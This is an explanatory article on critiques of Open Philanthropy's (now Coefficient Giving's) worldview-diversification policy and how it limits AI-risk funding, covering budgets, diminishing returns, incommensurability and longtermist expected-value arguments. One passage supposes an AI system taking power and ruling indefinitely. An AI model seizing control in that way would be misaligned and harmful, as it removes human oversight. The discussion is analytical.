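# Critiques of worldview diversification as applied to AI risk funding

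## What is worldview diversification, and what does AI risk receive under it?

Worldview diversification is a policy for giving away money when thoughtful people disagree about what does the most good. The funder divides its money among several rival sets of beliefs and spends each part by the standards of those beliefs, instead of backing only the set that looks best. It is the policy of Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Since 2015 the organisation has funded work on AI risk, the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe through misuse, accident or loss of human control. AI has become one of the largest items in its budget, but the policy keeps a good part of the money for other causes, such as malaria and the treatment of farm animals. Critics with widely differing views have attacked the resulting limit on AI funding.

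### The funder and its donors

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures (GiveWell, 2017). GiveWell researches charities, mostly in global health, and recommends those with the best evidence behind them. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, but Good Ventures remained its main source of money. Coefficient Giving's communications director writes in *The Story Behind Our New Name* that for most of its history the organisation worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

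Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped them give over $4 billion. Other donors have become more important. They supplied about 15% of the money in 2024, according to the chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, and over $200 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). When it changed its name, the organisation also turned its programme areas into funds that any large donor can join, so a donor who cares only about lead poisoning can now fund that work alone.

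### The terms

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and was its chief executive for years, introduced the term "worldview" in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The set includes moral beliefs about who counts, empirical beliefs about what works, and beliefs about method, such as how far to trust a rough estimate. For example, Karnofsky gives a figure of over 200 hens spared from cages for each dollar spent on campaigns aimed at food companies. Someone who thinks a chicken matters at least 1% as much as a human, and who trusts estimates of this kind, will see an extraordinary bargain, while someone who gives chickens no moral weight will see wasted money. Further facts about hens or cages may not change either person's mind.

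The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an update of January 2018, Open Philanthropy applied the idea to chickens. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a human's, and a 50% chance that they do not count at all. The expected moral weight of a chicken is then

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5% of a human.

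On that figure, helping 300,000 chickens is worth as much as helping 1,500 humans, so a grant that does so beats one that gives the same help to 1,000 humans. A grant that helps 100,000 chickens would lose, because it is worth as much as helping only 500 humans. Open Philanthropy called comparing every grant in a single calculation like this the "default approach", and expected it to put practically all the money behind one worldview, which diversification is meant to prevent.

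Instead, the update proposed dividing the capital into buckets, each reserved for one worldview and spent by that worldview's own standard. A bucket for people who care most about the distant future, for example, might fund both pandemic preparedness and efforts to improve how institutions make decisions. Each bucket also has its own bar for deciding whether to make a grant now or save the money for a better one, so a malaria grant never has to compete with an AI grant on a common scale.

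One of the worldviews is longtermism, the view that giving should be judged mainly by its effect on the long-term future. A longtermist who funds defences against engineered pandemics counts the people a pandemic would kill and also all the later generations who would never live if civilisation did not recover. Another is near-termism, the view that giving should be judged by the good it does within a limited time, such as the next 50 years. A near-termist who buys bed nets against malaria counts the children who survive because of them.

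### The policy in 2016, 2018 and 2025

In a December 2016 essay, Karnofsky defined the policy as "putting significant resources behind each worldview that we find highly plausible". He set no fixed share for each worldview and said that diversification does not mean dividing money evenly. His rough guess was that in areas such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, tens of millions of dollars a year over the following decade could probably fund the best opportunities, and that at that point ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much.

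The January 2018 update came closer to a budget. Open Philanthropy named three worldviews as especially salient: a longtermist one, a near-termist one that counts only humans, and a near-termist one that also gives animals significant weight. It then set out what it expected to recommend:

- at least 50% of all available capital to a cluster of longtermist buckets;
- something like 10% to a bucket for "straightforward charity", which for the near future meant GiveWell's recommendations;
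- at least $50 million a year to policy work and another $50 million a year to scientific research, for at least the next five or so years;
- a substantial sum, of a size still to be settled, to farm animal welfare.

Open Philanthropy said the items on this list were reasonably likely to guide its giving over the next one to five years but could easily change, and it left the final decision to the funders of Good Ventures. None of the percentages was for AI. Open Philanthropy thought that work to reduce global catastrophic risks (harms on a worldwide scale, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over advanced AI) seemed to be some of the most promising by longtermist standards, but that other causes, such as international peace, could also receive money from the same buckets. About a year later, Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that the update still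 accurately described the organisation's views on several specific issues, including how much to give to GiveWell's top charities.

The most recent statement of the policy is Coefficient Giving's explainer *Worldview Diversification*, which the *Coefficient Giving Newsletter* listed as a new publication in December 2025 (Klemin, 2025). It has four worldviews: Global Health and Wellbeing, Global Catastrophic Risk, Scientific and Technological Progress, and Animal-Inclusive. AI risk falls under Global Catastrophic Risk. Unlike earlier statements, the explainer gives no percentages, and Coefficient Giving says it has no "precise formula for balancing worldviews". Coefficient Giving also narrows the case for splitting to people who give very large sums across many causes, and says a small donor, or one with strong convictions, may do well to stay within a single area.

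### The money

Coefficient Giving reported that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, its highest annual total and over 50% more than in 2024. This is consistent with the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*, which gives a 2024 total of over $650 million.

How much of this went to AI depends on what one counts. The narrowest published figure covers only technical AI safety, which is research into making AI systems behave as their makers intend and testing whether they do. Coefficient Giving put it at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a wider figure that adds security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). On that count, AI received $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track in September 2026 to receive over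 $1 billion for the year. It received $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. The wider figure may still be too low, because Coefficient Giving does not specify whether it includes grants for AI governance and policy.

Funding for GiveWell's recommendations, the yardstick of "straightforward charity", has changed just as abruptly. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) put that allocation at a little over 10% of the giving expected for 2026, close to the share proposed in 2018. Seven months later, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) raised the allocation more than fivefold, which it described as a one-off surge.

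| Year | All giving | AI: technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Technical AI safety alone | Biosecurity | GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | over $170M | – | – | – | about $70M |
| 2024 | over $650M | $168M | $46M | $30M | $87M |
| 2025 | over $1B | $351M | $157M | $65M | part of $300M committed in 2023 for three years |
| 2026 | – | over $1B expected | – | over $150M by September | $1B set aside |

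The 2018 total is the sum of two figures from Karnofsky's review: "well over $100 million" in grants and about $70 million for GiveWell's charities. The $87 million for 2024 comes from Berger.

The closest figure to a total for catastrophic risks is the sum of the AI and biosecurity columns, which was $198 million in 2024 and $416 million in 2025, and will be more than $1.15 billion in 2026 if the forecast for AI holds. That sum was at most 30% of all giving in 2024 and at most 42% in 2025. AI alone received roughly a quarter of all giving in 2024 and roughly a third in 2025.

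These fractions don't show that longtermist causes have received less than the "at least 50%" set out in 2018. That figure was a share of all the capital that Good Ventures would ever make available, whereas the table shows the money granted in a given year, and a bucket's unspent money can be saved for later years. According to Karnofsky's review of 2018, GiveWell's charities received around 40% of that year's grants, against a target of 10% of capital, while Open Philanthropy chose to hold more money in reserve, partly for longtermist work that could not yet absorb it.

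The yearly figures are also flawed. The AI and biosecurity figures are for commitments, which can cover several years. For example, the 2026 grants include a three-year renewal of $68 million for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The totals for all giving include money from donors who may never have considered causes other than the one they fund. Berger warned in 2025 that the distribution of grants across causes was becoming a less reliable guide to what the leadership would choose if it could choose freely.

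Outsiders also cannot use public records to compute a share for AI risk, or for longtermist causes as a whole, that is comparable with the 2018 target. The grants database left out most money from donors other than Good Ventures, and a commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025), an independent tally of charitable funding, estimated that it might be missing as much as half of the catastrophic-risk grants of 2025. According to a contributor to the forum thread *Eric Dalva’s Quick takes*, Coefficient Giving now lists only selected grants, on the pages of its separate funds.

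The table shows that AI giving has gone far beyond the scale Karnofsky had in mind in 2016. It also gives some reason to doubt that the limit binds tightly at present. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving wrote that it still faced some zero-sum budget decisions between worldviews, and warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. By September it expected AI giving almost to triple, and named staff time as the main constraint on its AI and biosecurity team. If that is right, a larger AI budget would not by itself have produced many more grants in 2026. But this is the funder's own account of a year in which nearly every budget was growing. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the same acceleration in global health and wellbeing. The largest grant in the organisation's history, to which Coefficient Giving (2026) contributed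 $212 million, went to bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its largest AI safety grant was $160 million, for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. When budgets stop growing, giving more to either area will again leave less for the other.

Some critics think AI risk receives far too little, either because humanity's future is at stake or because advanced AI may arrive soon enough to endanger people alive today. Others think it receives too much, because the danger is speculative and the grants might make matters worse. Still others object that the lines between worldviews are arbitrary and that fixed shares forgo gains from trade between worldviews. Some also suspect that the shares are based more on donors' wishes or the funder's reputation than on any principle.

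## Why split the money at all?

The obvious way to spend a charitable fortune is to find the best use for it and put everything there. Private investors spread their money because one bad bet can ruin them, but grants that achieve nothing don't bankrupt a foundation, so it can accept a high chance of failure if the possible good is large enough. Karnofsky accepted this in 2016, and also gave a reason to expect one cause to be far ahead of the rest. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, could save a year of life for about $100. Karnofsky's figure for cage-free campaigns was 200 hens spared from cages per dollar. If each hen gained two years of life that were 25% better, the equivalent of a year of hen life cost about one cent. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year counts as much as a human's,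 and still 100 times as much if the human year counts 100 times more. The two causes are close only within a narrow range of weights.

The funder has offered four main reasons for splitting the money: extra money in one cause achieves less and less, rival values can't be measured on a common scale, people with different values would have agreed to share, and a foundation works better when it supports many causes. Every critic of the limit on AI funding disputes at least one of these reasons.

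### Diminishing returns

Karnofsky guessed that ten times the money does about twice the good. He applied this guess to an imaginary funder with ten worldviews to choose from, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget does X units of good in an ordinary worldview, it does 5X in the best one.

- If the funder puts everything into the best worldview, it spends ten times as much there and does twice the good: 2 × 5X = 10X.
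- If it splits the money evenly, it does 5X + 9 × X = 14X.

The even split does 1.4 times as much good, even though the funder knows which worldview is best.

A funder can do better still with an uneven split. If ten times the money always does twice the good, then good grows as money raised to the power 0.301, because 10^0.301 = 2. Let v be the value of a worldview compared with an ordinary one, and m the money it receives. The good done is proportional to v × m^0.301, and the good done by the last dollar is proportional to v × m^(−0.699). The total is highest when the last dollar does equal good everywhere, since otherwise the funder could gain by moving a dollar. That condition gives

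m ∝ v^(1/0.699) = v^1.43.

A worldview five times as good should therefore get 5^1.43 ≈ 10 times as much money as each of the other nine. Its share is 10/(10 + 9), or about 53%, and each of the others gets about 5%. The total good rises to about 15.7X.

This would be a respectable defence of a large but limited budget for AI risk. But the best split changes quickly as the gap between worldviews grows:

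| Value of the best worldview (the other nine = 1) | Its share under the best split | Good done by an even split | Good done by giving it everything | Good done by the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53% | 14X | 10X | 15.7X |
| 10 | 75% | 19X | 20X | 24.5X |
| 100 | 98.8% | 109X | 200X | 201.7X |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 1,009X | 2,000X | 2,000.6X |

Giving everything to the best worldview beats an even split once that worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. When it is 1,000 times as good, a funder with $1 billion should leave only about $50,000 for each of the other nine. Karnofsky concluded without the formula that the argument for splitting holds only for worldviews of reasonably similar expected value, and that a gap of several orders of magnitude probably outweighs diminishing returns.

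The answer also depends heavily on how fast returns fall. Karnofsky's ratio was only a rough guess, and he exempted cash transfers to the global poor, where he saw little decline. If ten times the money did five times the good, the worldview with a fivefold advantage should get 96% of the budget, instead of 53% under his ratio. AI safety can absorb far more money now than in 2016. This doesn't show how much good the extra money does, but it is a reason not to apply the old ratio to present budgets.

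Karnofsky also considered what happens if the funder has misjudged the worldviews. Suppose one of the ten, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000X and another is worth nothing. An even split is certain to fund the 1,000X worldview and does at least 1,008X of good. A funder that bets everything on the apparent favourite has a one in ten chance of picking that worldview, and can expect to do about 208X of good.

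The example depends on the surprise being equally likely in every worldview. Once the funder allows for it, a tenth of the budget has an expected value of 104X in the favourite worldview and 100.8X in any other, so the fivefold advantage almost vanishes. A longtermist would reply that a thousandfold surprise is much more likely in work on the survival of civilisation than in bed nets. If so, the funder should concentrate its money after all.

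Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, did not think diminishing returns could justify the split between longtermist and near-termist giving. In a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, she said that diminishing returns support diversification much more within a worldview than across worldviews. A longtermist who thinks the future is 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present will nearly always fund another long shot at protecting it, or save the money, rather than buy bed nets. Even at 10 orders of magnitude, the formula above would leave an ordinary worldview less than a thousandth of a cent out of $1 billion. Diminishing returns do explain why a longtermist funds both AI safety and biosecurity. Cotra thought that AI was probably the bigger problem but that the last dollar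 spent on it would do less good than a dollar spent on biosecurity.

### Cluster thinking

The case from diminishing returns therefore depends on the worldviews being close in value. Karnofsky thought they were "in the same ballpark of expected value", and said his reasons were probably something like cluster thinking, which GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) explains. A sequence thinker builds one model, makes a best guess at every step and accepts the result. A cluster thinker weighs the conclusions of several models and limits the influence of any model that is very uncertain. For a cluster thinker, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

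GiveWell's example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research might improve the odds of space colonisation. The sequence thinker halves the estimate for the vaccines twice, to allow for optimism and for weaknesses in the organisation, and cuts the estimate for space research by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn. This leaves 1/4 of the estimate for the vaccines and 1/8,000 of the estimate for space research. The sequence thinker still chooses space research if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, which is easy to reach by counting everyone who might live on other planets. The cluster thinker counts the calculation as one point in favour of space research, but she chooses the vaccines because they have expert opinion, the better organisation and the record of similar charities in their favour.

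GiveWell defended this caution by pointing out that an error in one step can invalidate a long argument. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, made a ten-step case for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and gave each step a probability between 50% and 80%. If the true probability of a single step were 1 in 100,000, the conclusion would be badly wrong. Good forecasters also combine several models, and if one model's result differed from the rest by a factor of ten billion, they would suspect a coding error.

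That is a good reason to distrust enormous estimates, but it doesn't settle how much influence they should still have. GiveWell conceded that the method can produce strange results, such as giving the same weight to "this charity seems better run" and "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important".

Cluster thinking also wouldn't support a permanent limit on AI funding. It restricts the influence of uncertain arguments, regardless of the probability of catastrophe they imply, and GiveWell said that the way to change a cluster thinker's mind is to reduce the uncertainty. If the evidence that advanced AI is dangerous becomes more solid, a cluster thinker should give it more weight.

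### No common scale

The ratios in the table make sense only if the funder can measure all the worldviews in the same units. Open Philanthropy argued in 2018 that a funder sometimes cannot, and that the choice of unit can then decide the answer. The funder in the earlier example valued a chicken at 0.5% of a human, the average of 1% and 0%. In those human units, one human is worth 200 chickens.

Now measure in chickens. On the view that gives chickens weight, a human is worth 100 of them. On the other view a human is worth an astronomical number, say a billion. The average is

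0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 500 million chickens.

The funder's beliefs have not changed, but a human is now worth 500 million chickens instead of 200. Helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans when measured in human units, but far worse in chicken units. Open Philanthropy found human units more intuitive, because someone who gives animals moral weight does seem to see more at stake in the world, but it knew of no clear principle for choosing between the two units. It saw the same difficulty in weighing a vast, happy future population that might never exist against better lives for a moderate number of people.

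It also described a practical kind of incommensurability, which has more to do with method. Some near-termists reject longtermism because they distrust radical conclusions drawn from speculation about the distant future. If a funder answers them with an expected-value calculation in which a speculative estimate of future lives outweighs everything else, the funder has assumed that their objection is wrong.

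Getting from incommensurability to a budget is harder. Open Philanthropy considered dividing the money equally, but called that "blunt and unprincipled". It suggested starting from credence (how likely it was to endorse a worldview after long reflection) and then giving more to worldviews with more at stake. In its example, the funder has 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, but if B is correct, its opportunities are 1,000 times as good as A's would be if A were correct. By credence alone, B gets 20% of the money. In a single expected-value calculation, B scores 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 against 0.8 for A, which makes it 250 times as good, and with Karnofsky's rate of diminishing returns its best share is over 99.9%. Open Philanthropy expected to compromise between the two methods but had no settled way of doing so, which leaves room for almost any AI budget between those two results.

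Coefficient Giving has since moved towards allocating money by credence. In its current explainer, it calls incommensurability the most compelling case for diversification, and says it generally divides money according to how credible or well supported it finds each worldview overall. It admits that this approach will not maximise good by any single standard, and that the underlying philosophy is controversial. It still offers diminishing returns as a supporting argument, though it concedes that this has less force when one worldview looks overwhelmingly stronger. Incommensurability is its reason for thinking that none does. To earn a larger share under this policy, a longtermist would have to show that longtermism is more credible, and showing that the future could be a million times larger than anyone had thought would not be enough.

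Defenders of the global health budget can use incommensurability to resist claims about trillions of future people, but it helps them much less against the claim that AI may soon kill people who are already alive. People who disagree about the value of chickens' welfare may have no shared unit, but an AI catastrophe would kill the same kind of people whom bed nets save. Open Philanthropy itself noted that a large enough reduction in catastrophic risk could be worth funding for the current generation alone. The lives of people now alive are an obvious common unit for that part of the case, so the dispute is mostly about the size of the risk and how much grants can reduce it.

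### An agreement behind the veil of ignorance

Even if two worldviews have no common scale, giving each some of the money needs a further argument. Karnofsky offered one by treating worldviews as people with different values. He adapted the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance and imagined these people negotiating before any of them knew how much money they would have. They might agree that anyone who became vastly richer than the others would support the others' causes too, up to the point of diminishing returns. He estimated that the rich person would then achieve about half as much by her own standards, while the others would be far better off by theirs.

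Ten people who each have a one in ten chance of receiving the whole budget can all do better by agreeing to split it. Without an agreement, the winner does 2X of good by her own standards and the others do none, so each can expect 0.1 × 2X = 0.2X. If they split the budget equally, each is certain to do X, which is five times as much. Nobody has to compare the value of helping chickens with the value of helping humans, because each person measures only her own cause. For the same reason, the result holds even if an outsider thinks one of the causes is 1,000 times as important as the others.

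The terms of the agreement depend on how much the negotiators know, as Cotra told 80,000 Hours. Suppose they agree on how to split the money before learning how dangerous the world is, and then discover that the greatest threat to humanity is an asteroid strike with a one-in-ten-million chance. The longtermist would surely have promised to give up money in a world that safe, in return for more in a dangerous one. But if they also know nothing about the size of the universe, the longtermist should trade away almost all her influence in smaller universes to have more in the largest. Since ours could always have been larger, she would be left with very little here.

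Cotra preferred to start from what people at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy expected in about 2010. Under this approach, if they were later surprised by how easy it was to help chickens, chickens should get more money. Her interviewer, Robert Wiblin, objected that there was no obvious reason to privilege the views of those staff in that year. Cotra agreed that the approach was messy and suggested dividing only about a quarter of the money this way.

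Such an agreement could also raise the AI budget. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2018 that, if its views on AI were correct, the present was an unusually good time to influence the long-term future, which favoured giving longtermists more. Its related "outlier opportunities" principle favours other causes. In its example, campaigns for hens do the equivalent of 5 years of human good per dollar, and GiveWell's charities do one year per $500. The funder then finds a rare-disease treatment that would provide 2 million years for $1 million, or 2 years per dollar. That is 1,000 times as good as the usual human opportunity but less than half as good as the hen campaigns. Open Philanthropy saw a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment anyway. The example supports making exceptional grants when they turn up, but a funder could do that without reserving money for human causes every year.

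The veil argument's weakness is that nobody made the agreement. The funder also decides which views are represented in the imaginary negotiation. Cotra said, for example, that Open Philanthropy excludes the view that charity starts at home. A funder who is simply unsure which values are correct may also doubt that there is anyone to be fair to. Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument was only a rough outline of a principle, and considered it useful mainly when a funder has no solid way to compare how much good different options do.

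### Practical benefits

The remaining arguments are about running a foundation well and do not depend on any theory of value. One is that splitting the money preserves what Karnofsky called option value. Finding good grants takes specialist staff and years of building knowledge and relationships in a field. A funder that has done this in several fields can expand quickly in any of them if it changes its mind, as Karnofsky had recently done on three important questions. It can also advise donors who do not share its best guess about which cause matters most.

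A funder can also apply what it learns in one area to others. By looking at an established field with many organisations, it can see what a newer one is missing. Open Philanthropy chose criminal justice reform largely because progress seemed achievable, which gave it a chance to see results sooner than it would from work on catastrophic risks.

Splitting the money also helps outsiders judge the funder by its results. Karnofsky thought that work on AI risk was more likely than not to have no impact. A funder that backed only such work might make excellent decisions and never have a success, or have one lucky success and look better than it was. If it backed ten independent causes, each with a 20% chance of a major success, it would have an 89% chance of at least one. If all ten failed, it would have some reason to question its methods. Karnofsky warned that the benefit was limited, because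 the funder would still be making few bets, all based on the same kind of reasoning.

He added that variety makes the foundation a more interesting place to work and keeps staff motivated when one cause makes little progress, but said this would not justify the policy by itself. Some of the other benefits he claimed concern the funder's reputation.

A funder can get most of these benefits without giving any cause a large share. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time specialist on a cause, supported by one to three colleagues, but thought that returns to further staff generally fell quickly. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2018 that attracting the best staff and grantees in some policy causes might take about $20 million a year. Ten programmes of that size would cost $200 million, at most a fifth of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. This crude estimate suggests that practical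 benefits can justify keeping a range of programmes open, but not a budget as large as the $1 billion set aside for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy was a bet on philanthropy by people who care about scale and reason carefully about how to help others, which she thought nobody had tried before. She did not want the whole experiment to look like a failure because the funder had staked it on one cause where results are slow and hard to attribute. Splitting the money let the longtermist team try to succeed through better philosophy and the near-termist team through better economics. The near-termist team compared hundreds of possible causes by the number of lives improved per dollar.

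Cotra compared following a philosophical argument to riding a train towards "crazy town". Near-termists get off before the stop at which preventing extinction is all that matters. Cotra had once been more willing to stay on, until she reached arguments that humanity is probably doomed or may be living in a computer simulation. Her discomfort with these arguments made her more sympathetic to people who had got off one stop earlier. She didn't claim that getting off could be defended with philosophical rigour, and a longtermist could reply that discomfort is poor evidence that an argument is wrong. Her defence is stronger as a point about institutions: a funder that may be wrong about something fundamental should not let its whole reputation depend on that one judgement. This is again a reason to maintain a serious programme outside AI risk, but it doesn't settle how large that programme should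 be.

If AI risk were 1,000 times as good a cause on a scale that everyone accepted, diminishing returns would justify spending less than 0.1% of the budget on everything else, and the practical benefits of diversification might raise that to enough for a few modest programmes. Anyone who wants to keep a much larger share for other causes has to deny either that such a scale exists or that a funder should trust its own estimate of the ratio. Incommensurability and the veil of ignorance provide the first kind of defence, and cluster thinking provides the second. Coefficient Giving says it might choose differently if it came to believe that one worldview overwhelmingly dominates.

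## Do the stakes of the far future require giving nearly everything to AI risk?

Some philosophers think that longtermism overwhelmingly dominates other worldviews. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, could support 10^23 people if each of its roughly 10^13 stars supported an average of 10^10. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he reasoned that cutting existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years in settling them. He argued that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

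*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends a more precise claim about the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend money on doing good. Strong longtermism holds that, in those decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future here starts roughly 100 years from now.

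In *against longtermism*, the blogger vmasrani (2020) took an earlier version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper to mean that people should ignore the effects of their actions over the next 100 to 1,000 years. Greaves and MacAskill accept that near-term benefits can be large, and claim only that far larger ones are available. The distinction makes little difference to a foundation with a fixed budget, because both readings favor funding work on the far future over bed nets.

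Applied to AI, the argument has six premises:

1. The future may contain vastly more people than the present.
2. Advanced AI is one of the leading threats to that future.
3. Money spent now can reduce the threat.
4. The value of lives adds up, and a life counts for as much in a million years as it does today.
5. A funder should do whatever has the highest expected value.
6. Nothing else the funder could do with the money, including preparing for pandemics or saving it, would help the far future more than AI grants.

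If all six are true, the funder should give nearly everything to AI risk. A committed longtermist could accept all but the last and still give most of her money to biosecurity. Bostrom's essay, for example, supports reducing existential risk in general and does not single out AI.

### From the far future to AI

Greaves and MacAskill begin with a future confined to Earth, with 10 billion people in each century for 10,000 centuries, or 10^14 lives. Settling the solar system would raise the number to 10^27, and digital minds spread across the Milky Way could raise it to 10^45. These numbers are so far apart that the expected number of lives depends almost entirely on the largest future a person takes seriously. A 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with 10^36 biological people adds 10^32 expected lives by itself. For their main estimate, they use 10^24, which they consider cautious, and they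 also test a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted one of 10^14.

They compare everything with bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction. This is well below the median of 5% in a survey of 352 AI researchers that they cite. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes. The chance that the $1 billion averts one is therefore

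0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

That is one in a trillion for each $100. Multiplying by the number of future lives gives the last row of the table.

| Expected lives saved per $100 | Main estimate (10^24 future lives) | Low estimate (10^18) | Restricted estimate (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
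| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the restricted estimate, only AI work beats bed nets, by a factor of 4,000. A reader who gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds would therefore have to accept the AI figures to become a longtermist on these grounds.

AI work is also 5,000 times as good as pandemic work in every column. Because the size of the future multiplies both figures equally, this gap comes entirely from the estimates of how likely each catastrophe is and how much spending helps. The comparison is uneven because the pandemic figure is for a $250 billion programme to improve health systems generally, which was not designed to prevent extinction, while the AI figure assumes careful targeting. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence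 on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

If the gap were 5,000-fold, biosecurity would get about $5,000 of every $1 billion at Karnofsky's rate of diminishing returns. Few people who work on these risks would defend that split, and Cotra thought the last dollar did more good in biosecurity than in AI. So the premise that AI is the best use of longtermist money is much less secure than the premise that the future is large.

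Greaves and MacAskill also single out AI because it could lead to what they call a persistent state, a condition that lasts for an extremely long time once the world enters it. They look for such states because the effects of most actions fade or become unpredictable over time. Extinction is one persistent state. Another is rule by an AI system that has taken power, or by a dictator who uses AI to make revolt impossible and then hands control to a machine with the same goals. Such a regime could last as long as civilisation does, so work that slightly raises the chance of a good outcome over a bad one could matter for just as long.

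Even people who think it is no loss if future people never exist have a reason to care about how AI affects the far future. On their view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people already alive, and Bostrom concluded that preventing it might then be very important without dominating everything else. But a lasting AI regime would probably rule over a huge population, so work on AI could make those lives better without changing how many there are. Much of that population might be AIs, however, so this argument depends partly on whether AIs can have lives that go well or badly.

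### Rejecting the values

The quickest way out of the argument is to discount the future. Suppose a life loses 1% of its value for each year that passes before it is lived. The restricted estimate has 100 million lives in each year, and their discounted total, continued forever, is

100 million ÷ 0.01 = 10 billion.

At one in a trillion per $100, AI work then saves 0.01 lives, less than half as many as bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill agree that even a modest discount rate would defeat their argument. But it is hard to see why suffering should matter less merely because it comes later. They point out that moral philosophers almost universally reject discounting well-being on that basis, as did 38% of the economists in a survey they cite.

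Someone might also deny that tiny benefits to enormous numbers of people can add up to a duty. An AI grant improves each future person's prospects only minutely, while a child who sleeps under a bed net gains a great deal. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton who fought in the Second World War would also have made almost no difference to any other individual, yet may have been obliged to fight. They conclude that even non-utilitarians should accept a duty to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high, the sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral rule forbids it.

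They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. A funder that moves money from bed nets to AI comes much closer to doing so, even if it doesn't know the names of the children the nets would have protected. This is a weakness in the argument as applied to a charitable budget, though it would only support spending something on people in need today, not any particular share.

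### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Even if the figures for AI are right, there is a 99.999% chance that the $1 billion averts nothing. Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer a tiny chance of an enormous good to a certain large one whenever the enormous good is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving 1,000 people for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die for nothing. They consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

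But refusing such gambles also has a drawback, which they explain with a 2020 result by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Someone who can save 1,000 lives for certain is offered a swap that lowers the chance of success by 1% of its current value and doubles the number of lives saved. This looks like an excellent deal, and so does making the same swap again. After about 2,750 swaps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a trillion. Someone who prefers each gamble to the one before it, and whose preferences are consistent, must prefer the last gamble to saving 1,000 people for certain.

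To avoid this, she has to refuse a swap at some point because it slightly lowers her chance of winning, however large the new prize is. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. They show that it leads to implausibly extreme caution in some cases and makes the right choice depend on parts of the world that the choice cannot affect. She could instead give up consistency, preferring each gamble to the one before it while still preferring the first to the last. Greaves and MacAskill think research on these alternatives is too undeveloped to settle the matter, but they suspect that the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism are too great.

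A large funder may not have to settle whether fanaticism, acting on tiny chances of enormous value, is reasonable. People wear helmets and seat belts to guard against risks of about one in a million, the risk of dying on a 35-mile cycle ride or a 500-mile drive. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI has a chance of making a difference ten times as high, about one in 100,000. For an individual giving $10,000, they consider a chance of one in 10 billion, far below the risks people ordinarily act on. The worry about fanaticism is therefore a better reason for a small donor to hesitate than for Coefficient Giving, which expects to spend over $1 billion on AI in 2026.

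That defence depends on the estimate of 1 in 100,000 being right. It also covers only the chance that the spending averts a catastrophe, while the main estimate of the future's size relies on further small chances that humanity will settle space or create digital minds. The restricted estimate leaves those chances out, and AI work still looks 4,000 times as good as bed nets. But even that estimate assumes that humanity will last about a million years, which critics of longtermism dispute.

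### Credence against stakes

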